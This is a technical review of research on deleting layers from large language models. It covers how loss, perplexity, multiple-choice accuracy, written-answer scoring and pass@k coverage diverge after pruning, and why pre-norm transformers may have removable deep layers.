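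Some flips matter little because the model already gave two options almost equal probability. The score may be enough for someone who needs a smaller model that passes a certain exam, but flips are better evidence of whether a layer did anything.

### When loss and accuracy came apart

Gromov and colleagues published the first clear case of loss and accuracy diverging as layers are removed from a model. They used seven open models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers. They removed increasingly large blocks of mostly deep layers from each model, using angular distance to choose the blocks.

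They tested each shortened model before and after light recovery training, in which they trained LoRA weights on 164 or 328 million tokens of C4. That is less than 0.02% of the about two trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama-2.

The researchers measured accuracy on MMLU and BoolQ, and loss on C4 text that they had kept out of the training. The models have vocabularies of different sizes, so they divided the loss by the loss of a model that guesses evenly among all V tokens:

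normalised loss = average next-token loss / log V

A normalised loss of 1 means the model does no better than guessing uniformly over the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, log V is 10.4, so a loss of 2.6 gives a normalised loss of 0.25.

After recovery training, MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat as the block of removed layers grew, then fell suddenly to about 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The drop came once 20% to 55% of the layers were removed, depending on the model family. The loss on C4 rose slowly and steadily through the same point, and in Llama-2-70B it was still rising slowly with 80% of the layers removed.

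The two measures were closer before recovery training, when the loss also rose sharply towards the level of guessing at about the same pruning ratio where accuracy fell. Training separated them by removing the jump in loss while only slightly postponing the collapse on MMLU. One likely reason is that the training text and the loss test came from the same collection, so the models were trained on the same task that the loss measures. Gromov and colleagues leave the question open.

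Multiple-choice scoring explains part of the pattern. On a single question, the correct option's lead in probability can shrink without affecting the mark until another option overtakes it. But leads differ across thousands of questions, so they should disappear at different points and accuracy should decline gradually. A sudden fall suggests that something shared by most of the questions failed at once, perhaps the model's ability to connect an answer with its letter. That failure can't be the whole explanation, because BoolQ has no lettered options and showed a similar fall.

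### Choosing layers by perplexity or by accuracy

The choice of measure also affects which layers researchers remove. Kim and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, removing seven or nine layers with no training afterwards. They chose the layers either to keep perplexity on C4 low or to keep the right answers to a set of common-sense questions more likely than the wrong ones, an objective they call the task likelihood margin.

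They ran seven search algorithms for each objective. The simplest was one-shot ranking. Others rescored the layers after each removal, tracked several partial solutions at once, or improved sets of layers through random changes.

Searches based on perplexity mostly removed runs of neighbouring layers from the middle and later parts of the model, while searches based on the margin spread their removals more widely. The resulting models had very different perplexities. The table shows the simplest algorithm's results, with perplexity averaged over three text collections and accuracy over six multiple-choice tests.

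| Model | Layers removed | Perplexity, chosen by perplexity | Perplexity, chosen by margin | Accuracy, chosen by margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 75.9% |
| | 7 | 21.0 | 166 | 62.5% |
| | 9 | 28.2 | 1,006 | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 74.1% |
| | 7 | 25.4 | 7,165 | 55.4% |
| | 9 | 32.4 | 54,071 | 53.3% |

The last model has a perplexity of 54,071 but answers more than half of the questions correctly. As in the earlier example with A, B, C and D, the margin depends only on how the supplied answers compare with one another, so a search based on it need not preserve their actual probabilities.

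Good accuracy didn't require such high perplexity, though. Another algorithm that also used the margin removed nine layers from Qwen3-8B and reached both a lower perplexity (61) and a higher accuracy (60.6%).

Kim and colleagues conclude that the objective affects perplexity and which layers are removed more than the search algorithm does, but that the two affect accuracy about equally. Under the margin objective, the seven algorithms' average accuracies on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B had a standard deviation of about 1 to 3 points, and the gap between the best and worst algorithm was 3.0 to 7.5 points. Longer searches didn't reliably improve accuracy. With seven layers removed from Llama-3-8B, the simplest algorithm took about nine minutes and reached 58.0%, while one that ran for nearly four hours reached 60.1%. The best result, 60.9%, took 71 minutes.

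They also ranked the seven algorithms by perplexity and by accuracy, and measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical and −1 means exactly reversed. The correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 when the search used the margin, and from −0.78 to 0.11 when it used perplexity, which suggests that lower perplexity sometimes went with lower accuracy.

These correlations are weak evidence, as Kim and colleagues partly acknowledge. Each is calculated from only seven algorithms, and with seven independent results a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 or −0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. The results also weren't independent. When seven layers were removed from Llama-3.1-8B, three of the perplexity searches produced identical perplexities on all three text collections, so they almost certainly chose the same layers. That leaves five different models, and with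 five, only a perfect correlation would be significant.

The perplexities were also very close. On Llama-3-8B with seven layers removed, six of the seven averages fell between 19.35 and 19.90. Ranking such similar models by perplexity is weak evidence of how perplexity and accuracy are related in general. The gap between the two objectives is much stronger evidence that the measures can diverge, because it involves differences of a hundredfold or more.

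### Correcting for chance

Papers often report the share of the original score that a shortened model retains. This makes multiple-choice results look better than they are, because a model that guesses at random still gets some answers right. A fairer measure, corrected retention, is the share of the original margin above chance that the model retains. The relevance score of Hinostroza and colleagues makes the same correction.

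Men and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B show how much this can matter. They compare deleting layers by Block Influence with LaCo, which merges layers, at the same pruning ratio of 27.1%. RACE-H is a reading test for high-school students. Chance accuracy is 50% on PIQA and 25% on the other tests.

| Test | Before | Method | After | Simple retention | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
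| MMLU | 45.39 | Block Influence | 43.96 | 97% | 93% |
| | | LaCo | 26.45 | 58% | 7% |
| RACE-H | 35.71 | Block Influence | 32.25 | 90% | 68% |
| | | LaCo | 22.61 | 63% | Below chance |
| HellaSwag | 71.26 | Block Influence | 53.02 | 74% | 61% |
| | | LaCo | 55.69 | 78% | 66% |
| PIQA | 77.91 | Block Influence | 66.43 | 85% | 59% |
| | | LaCo | 69.80 | 90% | 71% |

After subtracting chance accuracy, LaCo keeps almost none of the model's ability on MMLU, although its raw score is more than half the original model's. Block Influence still does well on MMLU after this correction, so that part of the case for redundancy doesn't depend on guessing. On PIQA, the model pruned with Block Influence loses 15% of its score but about two-fifths of its margin above chance. The correction doesn't change which method does better on each test, because it subtracts the same number from both scores.

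The Qwen3-8B model with a perplexity of 54,071 also looks worse after the correction. Its accuracy of 53.3% is 72% of the original score, but its margin above chance is only about 40% of the original margin.

The chance baseline for a multiple-choice test can be higher than one divided by the number of options. The answer to about 62% of the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ's standard test set is yes, so a model that always answers yes scores about 62%. When Men and colleagues removed layers from Mamba-2.8B, a language model that isn't a transformer, its BoolQ score rose from 60.67 to 62.2. The score may have risen only because the shortened model had begun answering yes to nearly every question.

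If the original model scores close to chance, no correction can make the comparison informative. Mamba scored 26.29 on MMLU before the removals and 24.32 after losing a quarter of its layers. Simple retention is 93%, but the intact model scored only 1.29 points above chance, so it had shown almost no ability on the test that the removals could reduce.

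## Writing an answer and reasoning at length

A multiple-choice test includes the right answer among the options, so a good score doesn't show that a model with layers removed could have written that answer itself. The most direct check is to delete a layer, ask the same questions in multiple-choice and written-answer formats, and compare the results.

### The same questions, marked two ways

*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* reports this comparison for MMLU. The researchers removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored each shortened model in two ways. Likelihood scoring compares the probabilities of the supplied options, while open generation lets the model write until it reaches a final answer.

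Under likelihood scoring, deleting a layer reduced accuracy mainly when it was one of the first few. Under open generation, deleting middle and deeper layers also caused substantial drops. The models, questions and deleted layers were the same, so the difference comes from how the model had to answer. A third method, which scored the likelihood of a continuation of the text, gave the same pattern as the first. Anyone who used only likelihood scoring would conclude that most layers are redundant for MMLU.

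The researchers conclude that reasoning over several steps needs the full depth of the model. That is one possible reason, but generation is also harder in other ways. The right answer has to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, not just three other options. The marking software also has to find the final answer in the text, so a model that answers correctly in an unexpected format may get no credit.

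The gap is wide in mathematics. On MathQA, a multiple-choice maths test, deleting any one layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by at most about 6 points. On GSM8K, where the model writes out its working, the most damaging single deletions lowered it by about 60 points. The two tests also have different questions, so this comparison isolates the effect of format less well than the one on MMLU.

In Qwen3-8B, the layers whose deletion badly damaged performance on GSM8K included 6, 23 and 35. Layer 35 is the last one, and a model's last layer often has a special role in choosing the next token, so we can learn little about reasoning in particular from its importance and more from that of layers 6 and 23.

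### How small errors compound

Men and colleagues suspected that errors accumulate as a shortened model writes. A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose each token has a probability s of surviving the deletion, meaning that the model still writes something acceptable at that point. If the tokens are independent, an answer of n tokens survives intact with probability

s^n

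| Length of answer | s = 0.999 | s = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 200 tokens | 82% | 98% |
| 5,000 tokens | 0.7% | 61% |

If s is 0.999, the same damage per token would be undetectable on MMLU, noticeable on a short maths problem and enough to make a long chain of reasoning fail. This could happen even if no layer were specifically responsible for reasoning.

The calculation leaves out the model's ability to correct itself. If the model fixed nine out of ten of its errors, a 5,000-token chain would succeed 61% of the time instead of 0.7%. If it fixed only half of them, the figure would be 8%. A deletion that made the model worse at checking its work could therefore make many more chains fail, even if it caused no extra errors.

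Real errors aren't independent either. Once a model has written a wrong number, it reads that number at every later step.

### Failures on the first token

Compounding can't explain a failure on the first token. To look for such failures, Shrestha and colleagues gave models 200 sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked which digit from 0 to 9 had the highest probability as the next token, so the models didn't have to write any working. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting a single layer near the middle substantially reduced accuracy, and these tended to be the same layers whose deletion hurt accuracy on GSM8K.

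They also removed seven of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, choosing them by Block Influence, and tested the model without retraining it. This time they scored the sums both by the first token and by a freely written answer. In a separate test, the model had to supply the one closing bracket missing from each of 200 Python expressions.

| Test | Intact model | Seven layers removed |
|---|---|---|
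| Sums, first token only | 96% | 37% |
| Sums, written answer | 80% | 22% |
| Missing bracket | 85% | 40% |

If writing out the answer added no further damage, the score for written answers would fall in the same proportion as the first-token score, from 80% to about 31%, but it fell to 22%. By this rough estimate, the damage visible on the first token accounts for 49 of the 58 points lost. The answers to these sums are very short, so errors have few tokens over which to compound. The test therefore shows that compounding isn't the whole cause of the loss, but not how much it matters over thousands of tokens.

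The bracket score is also worse than it looks, because a model that picked at random among the three kinds of closing bracket would be right a third of the time.

The same faults appear in longer answers. In one GSM8K problem about eggs, a shortened model planned the solution correctly but miscalculated 32 × 6 as 364 and then 364 × 7 as 2,448. In one program, a shortened model opened a square bracket and closed it with a round one, an error that stops the program from running. Deleting layer 23 of the Qwen model sharply increased mistakes of this kind.

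Summarisation mostly held up when Shrestha and colleagues deleted one layer at a time. XSum scores fell much less than maths and programming scores, except where the deletion made the text degenerate. A single wrong digit makes a calculation wrong, but a summary can still be good if a word changes slightly. Men and colleagues reported that Llama-2-7B collapsed on XSum, but they had deleted nine layers, so the two results don't conflict.

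Arithmetic doesn't explain most of the failures on GSM8K, however. Shrestha and colleagues had an AI model classify 100 wrong answers from the intact Qwen model and 100 from the shortened one, which had received some recovery training. Logical errors made up 67 of the intact model's wrong answers and 66 of the shortened model's, while purely arithmetic errors rose from 14 to 23.

Those are shares of the wrong answers, and the shortened model gives many more wrong answers. It fails about 71% of the problems, compared with 11% for the intact model. Scaled to 1,000 problems, the figures look quite different:

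| Cause of the wrong answer | Intact model | Shortened model |
|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 71 | 466 |
| Arithmetic only | 15 | 162 |
| Both | 1 | 35 |
| Format, or answer not found | 19 | 42 |

Arithmetic errors rose faster, but logical errors account for about two-thirds of the additional failures. Although these estimates come from small samples, they suggest that the loss of basic arithmetic is only part of the damage.

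### Long reasoning after one or two removals

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before answering, and they usually do better when they can write more. Researchers call this test-time scaling. It can be sequential, with one longer chain, or parallel, with several separate attempts at the same problem.

Wang and colleagues tested both kinds in Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, a model trained to reason using 1,000 worked examples. For sequential scaling, they allowed between 512 and 8,192 tokens of thinking. The problems came from MATH500 (competition maths problems), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and AIME24 (the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition). They shortened the models by deleting the layers with the lowest Block Influence, by deleting the deepest layers except the last, or by merging layers with LaCo.

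Deleting 10% of Qwen3-8B's layers (about four of 36), chosen by Block Influence, reduced its AIME24 accuracy to near zero.

With one layer removed, Qwen3-8B still improved as its thinking budget grew, and on GPQA Diamond it sometimes matched or slightly beat the intact model. In s1.1-7B, removing one layer substantially weakened the benefit of longer thinking, and removing two eliminated it. The models differ in training and number of layers, so the comparison doesn't show why Qwen3-8B was less affected.

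Wang and colleagues also give AIME24 scores for Qwen3-8B averaged over the three ways of shortening it:

| Thinking tokens allowed | One layer removed | Two layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| 1,024 | 31.9% | 10.7% |
| 2,048 | 35.9% | 10.7% |
| 4,096 | 37.4% | 12.2% |
| 8,192 | 44.8% | 14.8% |

They say sequential scaling completely collapsed after two removals. In these averages, though, raising the budget from 512 to 8,192 tokens still added 7 points, compared with nearly 10 after one removal. The larger change was a drop in accuracy at every budget. Even at 512 tokens, accuracy fell from 35% to 8%, which is hard to attribute only to errors building up over thousands of tokens of thinking. However, the budget doesn't cover the final answer, where a model can keep reasoning.

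The shortened models often got stuck in loops. Wang and colleagues counted a response as looping if any run of 30 tokens appeared at least ten times. In s1.1-7B, the share of looping responses rose from 30% to 83% after deleting one layer chosen by Block Influence. In Qwen3-8B, it rose from 10% to 40% after deleting one layer and to 100% after deleting two. One problem was to find the smallest prime whose square divides n⁴ + 1 for some n. The shortened s1.1-7B correctly found 17, then repeated the same true statement about divisibility by 17 until it ran out of tokens.

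Several results suggest that loops don't cause the lower scores. When Wang and colleagues merged two pairs of layers in Qwen3-8B, only 10% of responses looped, the same as in the intact model. Yet this version scored no more than 16.7% on AIME24, even after light fine-tuning. Heavier fine-tuning nearly eliminated verbatim loops in all the shortened models but didn't restore their reasoning. Shrestha and colleagues found that removing layer 24 of Mistral-7B made its text much more repetitive, but its scores held steady because it rambled only after giving a valid answer.

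Discouraging repetition didn't help. Qwen3-8B with one layer removed scored 47.8% on AIME24, and penalising tokens that had already appeared lowered this to 12.2% at the strongest setting. This is weak evidence about loops, because Wang and colleagues report the test only for shortened models. The same penalty might also hurt an intact model, since a maths solution has to keep repeating its own symbols.

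The shortened models also checked their work less. Wang and colleagues used another AI model to count three habits in s1.1-7B's AIME24 responses, excluding unproductive loops. After they deleted one layer chosen by Block Influence, the average number of verification steps per response fell from 2.2 to 0.9, and the average number of revisions to earlier steps fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The model also broke problems into fewer smaller goals. If errors become more common while corrections become rarer, more errors will remain in a long chain of reasoning.

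A poor choice of layers could have made these results worse. Wang and colleagues calculated Block Influence on text from books, and so deleted layers 20, 17 and 21 of Qwen3-8B. If they had used MATH500 problems instead, they would have deleted layers 2, 3 and 1 first. To test how much the choice mattered, they deleted each layer of both models on its own. Most of these deletions substantially weakened test-time scaling, so a poor choice of layers doesn't by itself explain the damage.

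### Answers that drop a few places

A model that stops giving the right answer may have lost the ability to find it, or it may still rank that answer among the most likely, but no longer first. These two cases look identical when the model answers each question once and always picks the most probable token.

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, tried to separate these possibilities by removing half of the individual weights in Qwen3-8B. They asked questions about passages of text in nine languages, and had the model both write an answer and choose from four options. For 28% of the questions the intact model got right in both formats, the altered model could still choose the right answer but could no longer write it.

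In those cases, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 among all possible next tokens, so the right answer had usually slipped only a few places. For questions the intact model already couldn't answer, the median rank was 17.

Sampling gave a similar result. Removing the weights lowered the model's accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8% when it always picked the most probable token. But the share of questions for which at least one of ten random samples was right barely changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%.

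This result may not apply directly to layer deletion, because removing half the weights leaves every layer in place, so a signal can still pass through the same sequence of steps. The task is also much easier than a maths problem, since the model usually only has to find the answer in the passage. The wrong options came from other questions, so choosing the right one may need little understanding.

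Some of the failures may not be real errors either. When asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model wrote "Around 1427" and the altered one wrote "the 15th century". The marking software counted the second answer as wrong because it didn't contain the expected text. Adding one worked example to the prompt cut the accuracy gap between the two models in Arabic from 12.5 points to 1.0, which suggests that the form of the answers caused part of the gap.

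The pattern also depended on model size. In Qwen3 models smaller than 8 billion parameters, removing weights hurt multiple-choice accuracy at least as much as written answers. For those models, Wen and colleagues think a real loss of knowledge is more likely.

### Sampling thousands of answers

Layer deletion needs its own test, and a difficult problem may need far more than ten attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model gives n answers to a problem and c of them are right, the estimate is

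pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Researchers then average this over all the problems. With one right answer in 2,048, a problem's pass@1 is only 0.05%, but its pass@2,048 is 100%. Pass@k with a large k, often called coverage, therefore measures how many problems a model can solve at all, however rarely.

Wang and colleagues took up to 32 samples per problem on AIME24. More samples helped the shortened versions of Qwen3-8B, but those missing two or more layers still scored far below the intact model. Thirty-two samples may have been too few to close the gap.

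Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, compared three ways of shrinking models whose MLPs are divided into experts, with no training afterwards. One removed experts from every layer, another narrowed every MLP, and the third removed whole layers. Song and Zheng sampled up to 2,048 answers for each maths problem and 512 for each programming problem. The table shows the results of removing a nominal half of the experts, MLP width or layers, with coverage averaged over two maths tests and two programming tests.

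| Model | What they halved | Total parameters | Active per token | Coverage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Nothing | 34.7bn | 2.95bn | |
| | Experts | 18.5bn | 2.94bn | 100.6% |
| | MLP width | 18.5bn | 2.38bn | 48.4% |
| | Layers | 17.8bn | 1.73bn | 9.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Nothing | 29.9bn | 3.58bn | |
| | Experts | 16.1bn | 3.58bn | 100.4% |
| | MLP width | 15.8bn | 2.46bn | 18.8% |
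| | Layers | 14.7bn | 1.92bn | 5.4% |

Removing half the experts made correct answers less frequent but didn't reduce the number of problems the models could solve. Averaged over the four tests, GLM-4.7-Flash's pass@1 fell to 76% of its original value, while its coverage (the share of problems solved at least once across repeated samples) didn't fall. Removing half the layers nearly eliminated coverage, so further sampling within the budget couldn't recover most of the lost answers.

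Smaller removals gave a different result. The 30 problems of the 2026 AIME competition show how the Qwen model changed as it lost more of its 40 layers:

| Layers removed | Right on one attempt | Solved at least once in 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.6% | 96.7% |
| 4 | 48.1% | 93.3% |
| 12 | 0.37% | 10.0% |

With four layers removed, the model solved 28 of the 30 problems at least once, compared with 29 before. But a test that allowed only one attempt would show a loss of more than 20 points. With 12 layers removed, the model solved only three problems.

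That last fall is much larger than it would be if every problem had simply become harder by the same factor. Song and Zheng describe a way to check this, which is to suppose that each of the intact model's right answers survives with the same probability a, set to match the fall in pass@1. A problem with c right answers before the removal then stays solved with probability

1 − (1 − a)^c

For the model without 12 layers, a is 0.37 / 69.6, or about 0.005. The intact model had solved 22 of the problems in at least half of its 2,048 attempts, so c is at least 1,024 for each of them, and the shortened model should still have solved each one with a probability above 99%. It solved three problems in total. For most of the 22, right answers must have become far rarer than the average loss implies, or disappeared.

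The way the model failed also changed. With 12 layers removed, 93% of its responses hit the limit of 8,192 tokens without finishing. Doubling the limit left that share unchanged and raised the number of problems solved only from three to five. Of the 61,440 responses with 20 layers removed, nearly half finished normally, but only two were correct.

### What coverage counts as a success

High coverage at 2,048 attempts doesn't by itself show that a model can still reason its way to an answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one within 2,048 attempts about 87% of the time. The result for four removed layers is more convincing because the model was also right on almost half of its single attempts.

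Song and Zheng describe a problem that the Qwen model, with a quarter of its experts removed, solved only by accident. Only one of its 2,048 answers was right, and the working in that answer contained two errors, of +243 and −243, which cancelled out and left the correct total of 393. That answer added 3.3 points to the model's coverage.

Coverage after layer removal was low even compared with random guessing, which would have produced about 61 right answers in 61,440 attempts. The model without 20 layers produced two. Besides losing its ability to solve the problems, it no longer produced a wide spread of plausible answers.

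A rare right answer may also be of little practical use. With 80% of its experts removed, the Qwen model still solved 27 of the 30 problems at least once. But it needed 1,319 attempts per problem instead of 20, and about 60 times as many tokens, to reach 90% of the intact model's coverage. Someone also has to pick out the right answer from all the attempts. With 75% of the experts removed, coverage matched the intact model's 96.7%, but the most common answer was right only 66.7% of the time, down from 90.0%.

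### What the comparison leaves unmatched

Halving the experts and halving the layers leave models of similar total size, but halving the experts hardly changes the computation per token, because each token still passes through the same number of experts. Halving the layers cuts the active parameters by about 40% in the Qwen model and 46% in GLM-4.7-Flash. This loss of computation could explain part of the gap in coverage.

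The lower number of active parameters probably isn't the whole reason. The Qwen model without 12 of its layers has 24.6 billion parameters in total and 2.22 billion active per token. A version with 40% narrower MLPs has fewer parameters in total (21.5 billion) and only slightly more active (2.49 billion). The narrower model solved 63% of the 2026 AIME problems at least once, while the one with fewer layers solved 10%. Song and Zheng found a similar difference in Qwen3.5-4B, which has no experts. Narrowing its MLPs by a quarter preserved more coverage on both maths tests than removing a quarter of its layers.

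They also used a different score for each kind of removal: their own method for experts, a gradient score for MLP units, and perplexity for layers, which they rescored after each removal. Perplexity can be a poor guide to performance on written mathematics, as the single-layer tests on GSM8K showed, so a score better suited to the task might have found layers that were safer to remove.

The choice of layers can matter a great deal at this scale. Song and Zheng removed two of the 47 layers of GLM-4.7-Flash. The model solved 90% of the AIME problems at least once when they chose the layers by perplexity, but only 10% when they chose late layers by position.

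Song and Zheng tested every model straight after the removal, with no recovery training, so the figures of 9.4% and 5.4% were measured before the remaining layers could adapt. Removing half the layers breaks up the sequence they were trained in, while removing experts keeps it intact. Recovery training could therefore help a model with missing layers more than one with missing experts, which might narrow the gap between them.

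## Model family, size and original training

Gromov and colleagues pruned four model families using the same score, operation and test, but the share of layers they could remove before MMLU accuracy fell to chance varied widely. It was 45% to 55% for Llama-2 models, 35% for Mistral-7B, 25% for Phi-2 (a small Microsoft model) and 20% for the first Qwen models, made by Alibaba. The recovery training varied in length, but it delayed the drop only slightly, so the differences probably come mainly from the models.

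The families differ in almost every respect, but Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and about seven billion parameters. Mistral-7B collapsed after losing about 11 layers and Llama-2-7B after at least 14, so neither size nor number of layers can explain that gap. Training data, length of training and details of design could still explain it.

### Whether newer models keep the order

Newer models from the same families have their sensitive layers at different depths. Shrestha and colleagues deleted single layers from the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, then tested the models on written maths, programming and summaries. Removing some of the early layers had little effect on Qwen, while Llama could lose some of its deeper ones. Arithmetic failed most often when they removed deep layers from Qwen or middle layers from Llama.

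The procedure behind the 2024 thresholds mostly removes deep blocks, so a family whose important layers are deep would collapse early, even if it had many removable layers elsewhere. The thresholds may therefore partly measure how well each family suits the procedure.

On other measures, newer Qwen models don't look unusually fragile. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, deleted single layers from Qwen3-8B and found that many of the deletions beyond the 18th layer had little effect on MMLU. Garcia removed five layers each from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, rescoring after each removal, and perplexity rose by 46.2% in the Qwen model and 57.2% in the Llama model. The Llama model was therefore the more fragile of the two, the reverse of the 2024 order, although five layers are a slightly smaller share of Qwen3-8B's 36 than of Llama's 32. Neither study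 removed enough layers to show where MMLU would collapse, so the results cast doubt on the 2024 order but don't establish a new one.

### Why later layers turn the stream less

One proposed explanation for why deep layers can be removed applies to every pre-norm model. The residual stream grows with depth, while normalisation keeps the input to each sub-layer the same size. Layers with weights of similar size therefore add vectors of similar length throughout the model, and these change the stream's direction less as it grows.

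*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works through the simplest case. Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1 in a random direction, independent of all the others. The squared length of a sum of vectors is the sum of their squared lengths plus twice the dot product of each pair. For independent random directions the dot products average zero, so after l contributions

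average of ‖x‖² = 1 + 1 + … + 1 = l

The stream is then about √l long. The next layer again adds a vector of length 1, so its update relative to the stream is

‖update‖ / ‖x‖ ≈ 1/√l

The update is roughly at right angles to the stream, so the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output is √(l/(l+1)). Subtracting this from one gives Block Influence:

| Contributions already in the stream | Length of stream | Relative update | Turn in direction | Block Influence |
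|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 45° | 0.293 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 27° | 0.106 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 14° | 0.030 |
| 64 | 8 | 0.125 | 7° | 0.008 |

Deleting any layer in this example would remove one contribution of length 1 from the final vector, yet Block Influence is about 38 times lower in the last row than in the first. Deep layers would be safer to delete only because fewer layers come after them. A low score for a deep layer in a pre-norm model may therefore reflect little more than the layer's position.

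Trained models can depart from this case because their layers can learn to produce longer outputs. To change the stream's direction as much as an early layer does, a layer with l contributions before it would need an output of length about √l. *Learning in Compact Spaces* suggests that later layers in trained models produce longer outputs, probably through a learned scaling factor in each normalisation step. But longer outputs also make the stream grow faster. If every layer added a vector as long as the stream and at right angles to it, the stream's squared length would double at every layer.

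### The Curse of Depth

Sun and colleagues use the name "Curse of Depth" for the tendency of deep layers to contribute much less than early ones, and they identify pre-norm as the root cause. Their argument is about derivatives, which measure how a small change in a sub-layer's input changes its output. Writing f for what the sub-layer computes from its normalised input, the derivative is

∂output/∂x = I + (∂f/∂Norm) × (∂Norm/∂x)

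The identity matrix, I, represents the change passing unaltered along the stream, and the other term is the sub-layer's response to that change. Normalisation divides the stream by its standard deviation, σ, so the response shrinks as σ grows. If the response is close to zero, a small change passes through the layer almost unaltered.

Sun and colleagues assume that the weights and the vectors in the stream are independent and normally distributed. From this, they prove that the variance σ² grows at least linearly with depth and at most exponentially. If it grows exponentially, the derivative from the first layer to the last stays below a fixed limit however many layers the model has. They take this to mean that very deep layers barely transform their input.

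They state in the abstract that the variance grows exponentially, but their proof shows only that exponential growth is an upper limit. Their formula multiplies the variance at each layer by about 1 + 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation, and this factor approaches 1 as σ grows. The variance therefore rises roughly with the square of depth. Deep layers would still respond less than early ones, but the decline would be more gradual than under exponential growth.

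Their experiment is more convincing than the proof. They trained two 12-layer models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where normalisation took place. One used pre-norm and the other used post-norm, as in the original transformer. Post-norm normalises the residual stream itself after each addition, which stops it from growing. In the pre-norm model, removing almost any one layer after the first barely affected scores on the ARC-Easy science questions. In the post-norm model, the early layers could be removed with little effect, while the deep layers mattered more.

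Since nothing else differed, this is good evidence that the position of normalisation affects which layers a small model can lose. Sun and colleagues found a similar contrast between BERT-Large, which uses post-norm, and three larger pre-norm models. That comparison is weaker evidence, because BERT was also trained on a different task and tested on different questions. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* reports an exception to the rule, a pre-norm model in which removing a deeper layer did more damage.

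### A remedy for the growing stream

Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which shrinks the normalised input to each sub-layer according to its depth:

input to the sub-layers of layer l = Norm(x) / √l

LayerNorm Scaling adds no parameters. In the 130-million-parameter model, it lowered the variance of the last layer's output from as much as 175 to about 25. It also improved perplexity at every size tested, from 26.73 to 25.76 at 130 million parameters and from 17.02 to 15.71 at one billion. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, it lowered the loss from 2.69 to 2.50.

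Controlling the variance may not be what improved perplexity. Sun and colleagues also tried scaled initialisation, an older technique that starts some of the weights at smaller values. The variance still climbed about as high as in the ordinary model, but scaled initialisation achieved about 70% of LayerNorm Scaling's perplexity gain at 130 million parameters and about 60% at 250 million.

In the simple case above, if a layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input, LayerNorm Scaling reduces the relative effect of later layers. Their contributions become shorter, and the stream's slower growth doesn't fully compensate. The 17th layer would change the stream by about 13% of its length, compared with 25% without the scaling. Any increase in the influence of later layers must therefore come from what they learn during training, not directly from the scaling.

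### Whether the remedy makes layers harder to remove

If growth in the residual stream makes deep layers removable, removing them should do more harm in a model trained with LayerNorm Scaling, which limits that growth. Sun and colleagues tested this on a 12-layer model with 130 million parameters. Removing one deep layer lowered ARC-Easy accuracy more with LayerNorm Scaling than without it, and the damage was spread more evenly across the layers. The result supports the proposed cause, but it covers only single deletions from one very small model.

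Larger models that had trained for much longer gave a different result. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, with and without LayerNorm Scaling. They then fitted a small adapter to each layer to turn its residual stream into a prediction, as if the model had stopped there. On a task of tracking the values of variables, the ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model reached its final accuracy by layer 18 of 24, and the one with LayerNorm Scaling peaked even earlier.

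Kapl and colleagues also computed a depth score, the average position of the layers weighted by how much skipping each one changes the predictions for later tokens. LayerNorm Scaling lowered this score at both sizes. It also didn't improve the loss at 1.7 billion parameters, which was 1.97 with the scaling and 1.96 without. A model that reaches its best accuracy at an earlier layer should be easier to shorten from the end, though these results don't come from deletion benchmarks.

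The amount of training might explain the disagreement. Sun and colleagues' billion-parameter model saw about nine tokens per parameter, while Kapl and colleagues' larger model saw about 235, so the benefit of LayerNorm Scaling could appear early in training and then fade. The studies also used different data and settings, and Sun and colleagues warn that LayerNorm Scaling works less well with scaled initialisation. Training one model with and without LayerNorm Scaling, and deleting layers at several points during training, would help settle the question.

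Kapl and colleagues' other experiment shows that late layers can matter a great deal in a pre-norm model. They started training with a few layers and repeatedly inserted copies of middle layers until the model reached full depth. The finished models had the same pre-norm design as the ordinary ones and trained on the same mixture of text, but their accuracy on the variables task kept rising up to the last layer. Skipping late layers also reduced their performance substantially more than in the ordinary models.

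Growing the 1.7-billion-parameter model in this way also raised its average score on maths word problems from 13.75 to 18.59, with the same loss and about 22% less computation. The architecture was the same, so the difference came from how the model reached its full depth. Pre-norm may make removable deep layers more likely, but it doesn't guarantee them.

### Alternatives from 2026

Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, try to limit the growth of the stream through sparsity, which they define broadly as anything that reduces how many parts of a network interact. Their examples include weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, and MLPs divided into experts. For a simplified network, they prove that each layer multiplies the variance by at most

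(1 + √(αρ))²

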